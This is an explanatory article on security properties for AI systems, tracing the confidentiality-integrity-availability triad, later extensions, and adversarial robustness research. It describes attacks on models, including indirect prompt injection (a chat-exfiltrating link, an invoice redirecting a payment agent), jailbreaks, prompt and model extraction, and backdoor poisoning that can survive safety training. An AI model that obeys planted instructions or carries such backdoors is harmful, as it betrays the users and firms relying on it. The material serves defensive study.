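# Security properties for AI systems beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability, and when to adopt them

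## The three classic security properties, applied to AI systems

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no permission to read, change, disrupt or destroy them. It aims to preserve three properties, usually called the CIA triad after their initials. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or interfered with how the system works without authorisation. Availability means that authorised users can reach the information and the system when they need them.

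The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability is decades older than today's AI systems, but it applies to them because they are computer systems with data to protect. Unlike most software, a model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that no engineer wrote and few can interpret. Many models also take instructions in ordinary language, and their behaviour depends on data that the developer may have copied from strangers' websites. Researchers and standards bodies have therefore proposed further properties, including robustness, fairness and accountability, and one 2024 proposal treats two such additions as optional. A further property is worth naming if an attacker can damage an AI system in ways that matter while all three properties of the triad hold. The team that builds or runs the system would then need to decide when to adopt it.

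### Properties, controls and threat models

Disputes about a new security property are often about how much the classic three already cover, so the exact definitions matter. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access to information and use of it. Its definition of integrity is wider than the everyday one, covering protection against improper modification and destruction as well as authenticity (the information really comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (a party to an exchange cannot later deny having taken part). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security use almost the same words, so American law also includes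 authenticity and non-repudiation in integrity, though a reader might expect them to be listed separately.

A security property is a condition of a system that must hold even when someone tries to break it. A control is a measure that helps the condition hold, such as encryption, an access list or a log. A control can work as designed while the property it supports fails. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of cryptographic methods that keep training data and model parameters secret throughout training. Even when these methods work, an outsider who sends queries to the finished model may still extract information about the data, which breaches confidentiality. Security teams therefore need a list of properties as well as a list of controls. NIST (2026), in an outline for predictive AI models, pairs the attacks in that taxonomy with controls from its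 general catalogue.

Whether a property holds also depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they can see and change. NIST describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Without a threat model, the claim that a model "keeps its training data confidential" is hard to assess, because it may be true against someone typing into a web page but false against someone who has the weights.

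### Confidentiality

A developer typically wants to keep four things secret: the training data, the weights, the system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's input) and users' conversations. There are known attacks on each.

Training data leaks because neural networks memorise some of it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites extraction attacks that recover long passages word for word, even from commercial chatbots. Another attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model trained on the records of people who defaulted on loans, where membership alone exposes a person's financial history.

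In the usual method, the attacker first trains "shadow" models that imitate the target, keeping track of which records were used for training and which were left out. The attacker then trains another model to tell the two groups apart from the shadow models' outputs. Finally, without breaking into a database, the attacker uses this model to infer from the target's output whether the record of the person of interest was in its training data.

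Model extraction targets the weights in a similar way. The attacker sends many chosen inputs and uses the outputs to infer the model's parameters or build a copy that behaves like the original. The copy has market value because leading models are expensive to train, and the attacker can also use it to prepare other attacks. In prompt extraction, the attacker sends inputs that induce the model to reveal its system prompt. Qi and colleagues report that attackers have leaked the prompts of many custom chatbots this way.

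For conversations, Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, that used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will later read. The assistant produced a link, and a user who clicked on it would have sent the chat history to the attacker's server. They add that the service provider can also be the adversary, since it can read every log on its servers. Encrypting the connection between the user and the provider does not prevent this.

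### Integrity

Integrity has two parts. System integrity means that the system performs its intended function, free from unauthorised manipulation. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. In an AI system, this data includes the training set, weights, code, software libraries and configuration files.

Attacks on system integrity often leave those files untouched. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past its safety guardrails, the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argue that breaking a guardrail is a security failure however useful the output is, because the guardrail is a critical property of the system. They are answering critics of jailbreak research,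 who object that the results are often harmless because a model's instructions for building a bomb tend to be naive and impractical. They also argue that studying guardrails in the abstract prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers may be more useful to an attacker. This second argument is more persuasive because it gives a reason to care about a failure before anyone has been harmed.

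Sources classify jailbreaks differently. Qi and colleagues treat them as attacks on integrity, as do Kiribuchi and colleagues. NIST also uses the triad (with "privacy" in place of confidentiality) but adds a fourth attacker goal for generative AI, misuse enablement, for attempts to bypass restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, and a user who wants forbidden help has a different goal from an outsider who wants to corrupt someone else's results. Both attacks still stop the system from performing its intended function, as long as that function includes refusing certain requests.

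A failure of data integrity can cause a failure of system integrity, and backdoor poisoning is the standard example. The attacker inserts training samples that pair a trigger, such as a small visual pattern or an odd phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this pairing but behaves normally until the attacker supplies an input containing the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. NIST notes that such backdoors can persist when other developers fine-tune the model, or even after additional safety training.

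It may be easy to get the samples into a training set. Publishers sometimes distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. To guard against this, a publisher can give downloaders a cryptographic hash to check for each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. But the check only shows that a file is the same as when the publisher found it. If the attacker planted the samples on their own website before the publisher compiled the list, every hash will match. Strictly speaking, nobody has altered any data without authorisation, but the trained model has a hidden fault, so the problem falls under the system integrity part of the definition.

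Conversely, a failure of system integrity can cause a failure of data integrity. Some companies connect a language model to a database so that staff can ask questions in plain English. An attacker who manipulates the input may get the model to change or delete records.

### Availability

Availability applies both to training a model and to serving it. In training, it means that the run produces a usable model. An attacker can prevent this with indiscriminate poisoning, which alters part of the training set to degrade the model's overall performance. A backdoor attack, by contrast, depends on the model appearing to work normally.

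An AI system loses availability when legitimate users cannot get timely answers. Attackers can flood it with dummy requests, as they can with any website, but they can do the same damage with fewer requests by using sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Large models are especially exposed because every answer already takes a lot of computation. Prompt injection can also reduce availability, since planted text can instruct a model to perform pointless tasks or ignore the real one.

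The table below maps common attacks to the triad, together with the access that each usually requires.

| Attack | What it targets | Property that fails | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Training data | Confidentiality | Queries to the model |
| Model extraction | Weights | Confidentiality | Many queries |
| Prompt extraction | System prompt | Confidentiality | Queries to the model |
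| Indirect prompt injection | Conversations, connected systems, the user's task | Any of the three | Control of material the model reads |
| Adversarial example | Model behaviour | System integrity | Control of an input |
| Jailbreak | Safety guardrails | System integrity | Control of a prompt |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data, then model behaviour | Data integrity, then system integrity | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
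| Rowhammer (flipping bits in a memory chip) | Weights, then model behaviour | Data integrity, then system integrity | Access to physical memory |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | Availability | Control of some training data |
| Sponge example | Serving | Availability | Control of an input |

### Why security plans for the worst case

All of these attacks involve an adversary, which is the main difference between security and safety. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, and much of it concerns accidents. Security work protects the system itself against people who want to exploit it. The two overlap whenever an attack leads to harm, such as when a jailbroken model helps someone hurt others. Some cases fall in between. Qi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in public when casual users fed it hostile inputs out of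 curiosity or for amusement.

Safety engineers can often reason about averages because accidents follow fairly stable patterns. With enough data, they can estimate how often a fault will occur in normal use and work to make it rarer. Attackers, however, choose their inputs deliberately. According to Qi and colleagues, a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it.

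The loss L(m, x) measures how badly model m performs on input x. A developer who wants to reduce accidents looks for the model with the lowest average loss over a realistic collection of inputs. One who expects attacks instead minimizes the highest loss over all inputs the attacker can choose under the threat model. Researchers later developed measures of robustness from this worst-case approach.

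Even an attacker with no special insight benefits from being able to try again. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 100 tries on average, and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 300 tries, it is about 95%. If the provider blocks the account after ten tries, the chance stays just below 10%, which is why query limits are a useful control.

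In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing. But an attacker who studies each refusal and rewords the request may succeed more often than calculated.

Security researchers therefore tend to lose confidence in a defence as soon as one attack gets past it. Applying that standard to everything can mislead. The training and filters that fail against jailbreaks still reduce accidental harm, as Qi and colleagues point out, and a developer who discarded them would leave ordinary users worse off. The opposite mistake is to assume that a safety programme will also deal with attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

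### Three imagined systems

The triad asks different things of different systems, depending on who can reach them and what they can do. Consider three imagined cases.

A bank uses a model trained on records of past borrowers to score loan applications, and loan officers rely on the score when they approve or refuse an applicant. Applicants never see the model, but they supply some of its inputs, such as their stated income. Confidentiality mainly concerns the past borrowers, because a membership inference attack could reveal their defaults. Integrity requires that nobody tampers with the records or fills in the form in a way that produces a false score. Availability is a modest concern because most applicants can wait an hour for a decision.

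A company offers a text-and-image generator to anyone with a web browser. The most likely attacker is an account holder, who can try one prompt after another. The company wants to keep its weights and system prompt secret, stop users from getting past the guardrails, and keep the service running when someone sends it sponge examples. It also has to worry about strangers poisoning its training data, which comes largely from the public web.

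The last system is an AI agent, meaning one that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, with limited human direction. It reads a firm's emails and invoices and pays suppliers from the firm's bank account. Strangers cannot query it directly, but any of them can send it an invoice. That may be enough to manipulate it, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. A line of text in an invoice could direct the agent to pay a different account, while the weights and the firm's records remained unaltered and the service ran normally. Under the triad, this is a failure of system integrity, provided that the firm can say what the agent was intended to do, such as pay genuine invoices and not follow whatever instructions it reads.

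## 1970s to 2013: the first proposals to add to the triad

The triad began as a list of ways security can fail. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described three kinds of unauthorised act in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use to others. They credited the grouping to security specialists such as James Anderson. They were mainly interested in computers shared by many people with different permissions. An airline, for example, might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats but not print the passenger list, so that a manager would have to review any police request for it.

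Each kind of violation covered more than its name suggests. Release of information could include traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers some of the content from it. It also included unauthorised use of a proprietary program, which is closer to theft than to a leak. Denial of use included crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer. "Unauthorised" meant against the wishes of the person who controls the information. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

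The words confidentiality, integrity and availability seem to have first appeared together a little later. The earliest joint mention found by Comparitech, a technology website, is in a 1977 NIST publication. Saylor Academy's *Timeline of the History of Information Security* traces the term "CIA triad" to a 1989 NASA security plan, but adds that it could date from 1986. According to the timeline, confidentiality came first because the defence sector led the field. Integrity became more important in the 1980s, when banks and businesses needed to know that nobody had tampered with their data, and availability was recognised after the Morris worm disrupted the internet in 1988. Saltzer and Schroeder had listed denial of use 13 years before the worm, so these dates show when people began to pay attention to each property rather than when it was first described.

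### Why three properties seemed too few

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that security is a negative requirement. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use of information, and to prove that it does, someone has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They therefore recommended taking a broad view of the problem and warned that a narrow one could lead to false confidence. They were writing about mechanisms such as passwords and access lists, but the warning also applies to a short list of properties, because a team that checks only confidentiality, integrity and availability may miss a threat that fits under none of them.

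Their paper also includes the idea of accountability, which does not fit under any of the three violations. Its glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If someone abuses a permission, investigators need to know whose permission it was.

Telephone companies met the same problem when they moved their networks onto internet technology in the early 2000s. In *Security in Carrier Class Server Applications for All-IP Networks*, Chatel, Dagenais and colleagues describe theft of service, where a customer gets a better grade of service than they pay for. They also describe attackers who impersonate a particular person and commit crimes the police are likely to detect, so that the victim faces the charges. Neither attacker needs to read a secret, alter a stored record or stop anyone else from using the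 network. Chatel and colleagues say that security specialists often add accountability and privacy to the triad.

### Authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation

Authenticity requires people, systems and information to be what they claim to be. A false invoice sent in a supplier's name lacks authenticity, even if nobody altered it on the way. Bitzer, Brinz and Ollig (2021), in *Disentangling the Concept of Information Security Properties*, reviewed 69 papers, standards and laws and found that some definitions of authenticity cover only data, others cover only transactions or people, and some require the information to be true as well as genuine.

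Accountability means that every action can be traced to one identified person, organisation or system that answers for it. Suppose five clerks share a password and one of them deletes a customer's file. The log shows which account was used, but the employer cannot tell which clerk did it. Bitzer and colleagues found that some authors stress tracing each action to a single entity and others stress holding that entity responsible, so their definition includes both. The classic definition depends on somebody having taken the action and on a good enough record identifying them, which is harder to assume when an AI system acts on someone's behalf.

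Non-repudiation, which rules out later denials, requires more than authenticity because the system must be able to prove what happened. A common way of protecting messages shows the difference. Suppose a customer and a broker share a secret key. The customer uses the key to compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, and sends it with an order to buy shares. The broker computes the tag with the same key. If the two tags match, the broker knows the order is authentic, because only the customer and the broker have the key.

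Suppose the price falls and the customer denies placing the order. The broker cannot prove otherwise in court, because the broker also has the key and could have made the tag. A digital signature solves this problem with two keys. The customer signs the order with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The court can then rule out the broker as the author, but the signature proves that the customer placed the order only if nobody stole the private key.

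Accountability and non-repudiation are easy to confuse, and some authors combine them. Chatel and colleagues define accountability as evidence of users' actions that the users cannot later deny. But a log that identifies each clerk may be enough for accountability inside a firm, even if an administrator could have edited it. A clerk who disputes an entry in court could still argue that the administrator changed it.

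### Parker's six elements

Donn Parker, an American specialist in computer crime, added authenticity, possession and utility to the triad in *Fighting Computer Crime* (1998). The six became known as the Parkerian hexad. Possession, which Parker also called control, means that information stays with those entitled to hold it. Utility means that the information is useful. Parker described the six elements as atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller parts, and said they do not overlap, because each refers to a different aspect of information. On his account, every security breach affects at least one of them.

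The usual example used to argue for adding possession to the triad is a thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN but never opens it. Confidentiality holds because the thief has learned nothing, and the card and PIN are unchanged. The owner should still cancel the card, because the thief could open the envelope at any moment.

In the envelope example, the owner also loses the use of the card, which looks like a failure of availability. A stolen copy of an encrypted file is a clearer example. If the thief cannot decrypt the copy, the owner still has the original, unaltered and ready to use. All three properties of the triad hold, but the owner no longer controls every copy, and the secrecy of the contents now depends entirely on the key.

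The six elements may be different ideas and still overlap, in the sense that one never fails without another. Bitzer and colleagues agree that possession can fail while confidentiality holds, but they add that every breach of confidentiality includes a loss of possession. If so, Parker was right that the two are different ideas, but confidentiality never fails alone. Some attacks on AI systems, such as membership inference, make that last point doubtful. Membership inference reveals whether someone's record was in the training data without giving the attacker a copy of it, and whether the developer has also lost possession of anything depends on how possession is defined.

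The case for treating utility as a separate property is weaker. The standard example is a company that encrypts its only copy of some data and then loses the key. The data are secret, unaltered and still on the disk, but nobody can use them. Parker's framework counts this as a loss of utility but not of availability. However, the international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines availability as being "accessible and usable on demand", so under that definition the lost key is an ordinary failure of availability. Bitzer and colleagues remove utility from their list of security properties, arguing that it does not specify what needs protection.

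### Two official approaches

NIST's *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security* (SP 800-33, 2001) set out five security objectives: availability, integrity, confidentiality, accountability and assurance. Accountability required that an entity's actions be traceable uniquely to that entity. Assurance meant grounds for confidence that the other four had been adequately met.

Of the two additions, only accountability is a security property, because an attacker can break it by deleting a log or acting under someone else's name. Assurance is a judgement about whether the security properties hold. It depends on how much evidence people have that the system is secure, so it may be low even for a system that nobody has ever attacked.

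ISO/IEC 27000, which sets the vocabulary for a family of security standards, took a looser approach. It defines information security as the preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A note adds that other properties, such as authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability, "can also be involved". Organisations may therefore add to the three core properties, an early form of the optional addition that Qi and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2024. The note gives no conditions for adding a property, so two organisations can follow the same definition and protect different properties.

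The note also lists authenticity and non-repudiation separately from integrity, while the U.S. Code includes them in its definition of integrity. A company that works with both texts could list the same protection under two headings.

### From eight goals to more than two dozen

*A Reference Model of Information Assurance & Security* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2013) lists eight goals: the triad plus accountability, auditability, authenticity (paired with trustworthiness), non-repudiation and privacy. Bitzer and colleagues cite Cherdantseva and Hilton among the critics who find the triad insufficiently detailed, and take from them the definition of auditability as the ability to monitor all actions within a system persistently, in a way that nobody can bypass. Auditability was therefore listed as a goal for general information security more than a decade before the proposals to require it of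 AI systems.

The review by Bitzer and colleagues shows how much the lists of security properties had grown. They searched for papers on security properties, added each new property they found to the search terms, and stopped when ten relevant papers in a row contained nothing new. They found 25 security properties and six "meta-characteristics", such as cost-effectiveness and usability, which describe how an organisation should approach security. They do not claim that the list is complete.

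| Proposal | Year | Added to the triad |
|---|---|---|
| Parker | 1998 | Authenticity, possession, utility |
| NIST SP 800-33 | 2001 | Accountability, assurance |
| ISO/IEC 27000 note | First edition 2009 | Authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability, as examples |
| Cherdantseva and Hilton | 2013 | Accountability, auditability, authenticity and trustworthiness, non-repudiation, privacy |
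| Bitzer and colleagues | 2021 | 22 others, by their own count |

The longest list has overlaps that the shorter ones mostly avoid. It gives accessibility and availability the same definition, because one of the reviewed papers treats the words as synonyms. That may explain why the table of definitions has 26 rows for 25 properties. Timeliness means getting resources quickly enough, which the definition of availability already requires. Consistency means that entities do what people expect of them, which is hard to distinguish from reliability, defined as consistency in intended behaviour and results.

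Other entries conflict, such as anonymity, which prevents anyone from identifying a user, and accountability, which requires that someone can. Pseudonymity is a compromise in which the user acts under another name but can still be held to account. A designer can choose among the three once they know the system's purpose, but no system can give a user both full anonymity and full accountability for the same action. Bitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not help organisations set priorities, which depend on the business and its data.

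Falade (2023) applied the list to AI in *Cyber Security Requirements for Platforms Enhancing AI Reproducibility*, using it to assess five websites where researchers share data and code, including Kaggle and OpenML. Falade's table sorted the properties under four headings: security, privacy, usability and trust. Confidentiality went under privacy, availability under usability and integrity under trust, which left none of the triad under security. Accessibility and availability remained separate entries with identical wording, so anyone who scores a platform against the table will count the same strength or weakness twice.

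There were good reasons for many of the added properties, but there was no agreed rule for admitting new ones, and a list that accepts every plausible proposal can only grow. Excluding the meta-characteristics helped by removing things that an organisation might want but that do not need protection from an attacker, though it did not remove duplicates.

### The separate-failure test

One way to find duplicates, called the separate-failure test here, is to check whether a proposed property can fail while confidentiality, integrity and availability all hold. The tester writes down what each of the three means, then describes a specific attack and checks whether each one still holds. If all three hold but the attack defeats the proposed property, that property covers something the triad does not.

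A candidate must first be a security property. Cost-effectiveness is not one, even though a system can waste money while the triad holds, because it does not describe a condition that an attacker is trying to break.

The definition of integrity affects the result most. Bitzer and colleagues found that authors define it less uniformly than any other property. A narrow definition requires only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation. The definition in the U.S. Code adds authenticity and non-repudiation. Bitzer and colleagues use a different and broader definition, a guarantee that all assets function correctly and as intended. The table below applies the test to three imagined cases under each definition.

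| Property and case | Integrity means unaltered data | Integrity includes authenticity and non-repudiation | Integrity means that all assets work as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession: a thief copies a model's encrypted weights and cannot decrypt them | Separate failure | Separate failure | Arguable |
| Authenticity: a stranger sends a firm a false invoice in a supplier's name | Separate failure | Failure of integrity | Failure of integrity if the system should reject false invoices |
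| Non-repudiation: a customer denies an order, and the broker has only a shared-key tag | Separate failure | Failure of integrity | Failure of integrity if the system should produce proof |

Possession has the strongest case for being a separate property because it overlaps mainly with confidentiality, not integrity. Whether confidentiality already covers it depends on the definition. If confidentiality means that no unauthorised person learns the information, stealing encrypted weights does not breach it. The American definition also mentions restrictions on access, and a strict reader could say that the thief broke those by copying the file, even without reading it.

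Authenticity and non-repudiation pass the test only under the narrow definition of integrity. The American definition includes both, so anything that breaks either one also breaks integrity. The results differ only because of the wording, and a false invoice is equally dangerous under both definitions.

The definition based on intended function causes a different problem, because what it covers depends on what someone intended. If a firm specifies that its payment system must record who approved each transfer, a missing name becomes a failure of integrity. Accountability is then no longer separate from integrity, and the same could happen to almost any property the firm writes into the specification. The system integrity part of the definition used for AI systems has this problem too, which helps explain why later authors disagree about how many properties AI security needs. The test is therefore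 useful only when the tester settles the definitions beforehand and applies them to every candidate.

*From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025) builds a taxonomy of security properties from public catalogues of known attacks. It puts authenticity and non-repudiation under integrity, which has 16 direct subdivisions, compared with three for confidentiality and five for availability. The paper then expresses the taxonomy in Event-B, a mathematical language for modelling systems, so that software can check it. This check can find errors in the model, but it cannot show whether authenticity belongs under integrity or beside it.

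### Keeping the list at three

The best argument for the triad is that people can remember and use it. Organisations have limited time and money for security, and managers need terms they can share with technical staff. A reviewer can ask three questions about every database or model in a company, but would struggle to ask 25.

Bitzer and colleagues also argue that the triad covers most security incidents, because other failures do damage through one of the three. Drawing on earlier work, they say that a breach of authenticity causes financial damage only when someone then violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. An intruder who logs in under a false name, for example, does no harm until they read, change or block something.

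This argument is somewhat convincing for intruders, but it depends partly on how Bitzer and colleagues define the triad. They chose definitions under which a breach has a direct negative effect, and they admit that the claim varies with the definition. To support a definition of integrity based on correct functioning, for example, they reason that an unauthorised change to backup data causes harm only if the main system also fails. The drawback is that a firm that ignores an altered backup will discover the damage when it most needs the copy, and security teams look for such faults early to prevent that harm.

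Some attacks also cause harm without breaching confidentiality, integrity or availability, at least on narrow definitions of those terms. Someone who faces criminal charges because of an impersonator is seriously harmed even if every file on the network is intact and private. Naming authenticity or accountability as a separate property draws attention to such cases. It may also lead a team to choose different controls, since encrypting a message does not prove who wrote it, and a complete log does not keep its contents secret.

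Current reference works still take both approaches. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source software security, includes authenticity and non-repudiation in integrity. Lasky (2024), in *Confidentiality, integrity and availability (CIA triad)*, says that the triad can be expanded to include them. Either arrangement can work if the people who use it know what each heading contains. With the shorter list, a reviewer may see "integrity", confirm that nobody has changed the files, and check nothing else. A team that keeps three headings can add questions under integrity about whether a file came from the person it names and whether the team could prove that to someone who doubts it.

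## 2006 to 2019: robustness becomes a measured property of machine learning

By 2006, companies were using machine learning to filter spam and detect intruders on their networks, so spammers and intruders had a reason to attack the learning systems. The researchers who first classified these attacks based their categories on the triad. Over the next 13 years, others developed ways to measure how well a model withstands an attack, and called this quantity robustness. Whether robustness is a new security property or a way of measuring integrity depends on what they measured.

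### Attacks sorted by the triad

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks in three ways, using the example of an intrusion detection system, which labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. The first is by method. A "causative" attack influences the training data, while an "exploratory" attack probes the trained system without affecting its training. The second is by whether the attacker wants to get one particular intrusion through or any intrusion. The third is by the security property the attack violates. An integrity attack makes the system label an intrusion as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable and the administrator may switch it off.

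Their table had no column for confidentiality, but later versions of the scheme covered it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) lists integrity, availability and privacy violations. In its scheme, an integrity violation gives the attacker access to whatever the classifier protects, an availability violation denies that access to legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from the classifier.

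These definitions suit a classifier that acts as a gatekeeper, but they stretch the words' ordinary meanings. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) point out that most "availability" attacks in this literature are large-scale violations of the integrity of the system's output. For example, a spam filter that discards genuine emails may still be running and answering on time.

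Barreno and colleagues used the word "robustness" only as a heading for a defence called regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. This makes it harder for an attacker to shape the model with planted examples. They did not propose a way to measure how robust the resulting model was.

### From counting errors to measuring attacks

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) came closer to a measurement. They trained classifiers to recognise malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each classifier counted how often about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing content can break a PDF.

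The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, then measured the share of malicious files that got through as the number of keywords the attacker could add rose from zero to 50. With only five to ten added keywords, the attacker nearly always got past a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score for the keywords. An ordinary test, in which the attacker adds no keywords, would not have revealed this weakness.

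They also varied what the attacker knew. One attacker knew the trained model exactly. Another had only 100 sample files and the target's labels for them, and used these to train a substitute model to practise on. In the basic version of the attack, the second attacker did only slightly worse than the first.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in image classifiers, which had no spammer or intruder to keep out. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong answer. They found one for every picture they tried in every network they studied, and it was usually too small to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

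Some of these pictures also fooled networks other than the ones used to make them. In one test, pictures made to fool a simple linear model also fooled a network with two hidden layers 48% of the time. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects it less than its owner might expect.

Researchers could now ask how far each input was from being misclassified, for any classifier, without knowing what an attacker was trying to get past it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples was the models' "linear nature". Earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. Theoretical work on the subject continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

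### Two meanings of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen by an attacker, and it concerns integrity. Robustness to changed conditions is the degree to which a model keeps working when the world differs from its training data, for example in fog or with a worn camera. It concerns reliability, and it matters even if nobody attacks the system.

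A model can do well on inputs with random noise and still fail completely on changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. Chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 caused errors on every digit.

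Technical documents do not always separate the two meanings of robustness. Berghoff and colleagues, in their advice on planning an AI system, cover both unfamiliar data and maliciously crafted inputs in a single entry for robustness. This is a useful reminder to consider both, but a buyer who sees one figure for "robustness" cannot tell which was tested.

An insurer might buy a model to check customers' photographs of damaged cars for signs of editing. The seller claims that the model is "94% robust", based on a test with dim, blurred and tilted photographs. The insurer is worried about a customer who keeps adjusting a faked photograph until the model accepts it, and it can learn almost nothing about that risk from the 94% score. A town that buys a traffic-sign reader could have the opposite problem. The reader may score well against tiny, carefully chosen changes to pixels and still fail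 when snow covers half the sign.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli explain why drifting conditions and attackers require different tests. Ordinary testing assumes that the data a model receives in use will resemble the data its designers collected. When conditions drift, the test is whether the model can recover quickly, but when there is an attacker, the designers need to find the most relevant attacks before they deploy the model.

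Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that a defence against adversarial examples may also make a model much more robust to common image faults, even after attackers have learned to bypass the defence. The finding does not mean that a model which copes with blur will resist attackers, so the insurer still needs evidence about attacks.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

To measure adversarial robustness, a tester first defines the set of changes that the attacker may make. For images, a common choice is to let every pixel value change by up to a fixed amount. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

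Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same set S to train models. They looked for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change and L the loss, as before. This is a minimax problem because the attacker maximises the loss and the developer minimises the result. According to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), other researchers had posed the problem in 2015, but the method of Mądry and colleagues became the standard one.

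In this method, called adversarial training, the computer changes each picture in a batch in small steps that raise the loss, pulling the picture back whenever it leaves S. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats the process with the next batch. The repeated search makes training slower. Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training needs a large network. Very small networks trained this way assigned every picture to the same class.

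The table below gives their results for a large network on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Test of the adversarially trained network | What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
| Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy | A similar network, but not the target's weights | 86.0% |
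| Examples made on an adversarially trained copy | A closer imitation, but not the target's weights | 64.2% |
| One-step search | Full knowledge | 56.1% |
| 7-step search | Full knowledge | 50.0% |
| 20-step search | Full knowledge | 45.8% |

The same network's accuracy ranges from 86.0% to 45.8%, depending on who is attacking it and how hard they try. These 2017 results should not be taken as a guide to current image classifiers, but any robust accuracy figure has to be read with the attacker and their effort in mind.

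Robust accuracy is also only partly a worst-case measure, because it takes the worst change δ for each starting picture but averages over the pictures. The 45.8% is a fair estimate of the chance that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker has to start from one particular picture. An attacker who can start from any picture will pick one where the attack works, which is more than half of them.

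### Why the test must adapt to the defence

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the tester may have missed a harmful change.

The PDF experiment gave an early warning of this. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. The attack followed the slope of the model's score towards "harmless", but the networks' scores were almost flat in many places, so the search stopped before making progress. Biggio and colleagues then changed the attack to also favour files that resembled known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction to follow and showed that the networks' apparent advantage was largely due to a weakness in the test.

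The same thing happened with adversarial training. Early versions trained networks on examples from a one-step search, and the networks resisted that search but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy even when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can identify, so the paper's test must have missed this obvious attack.

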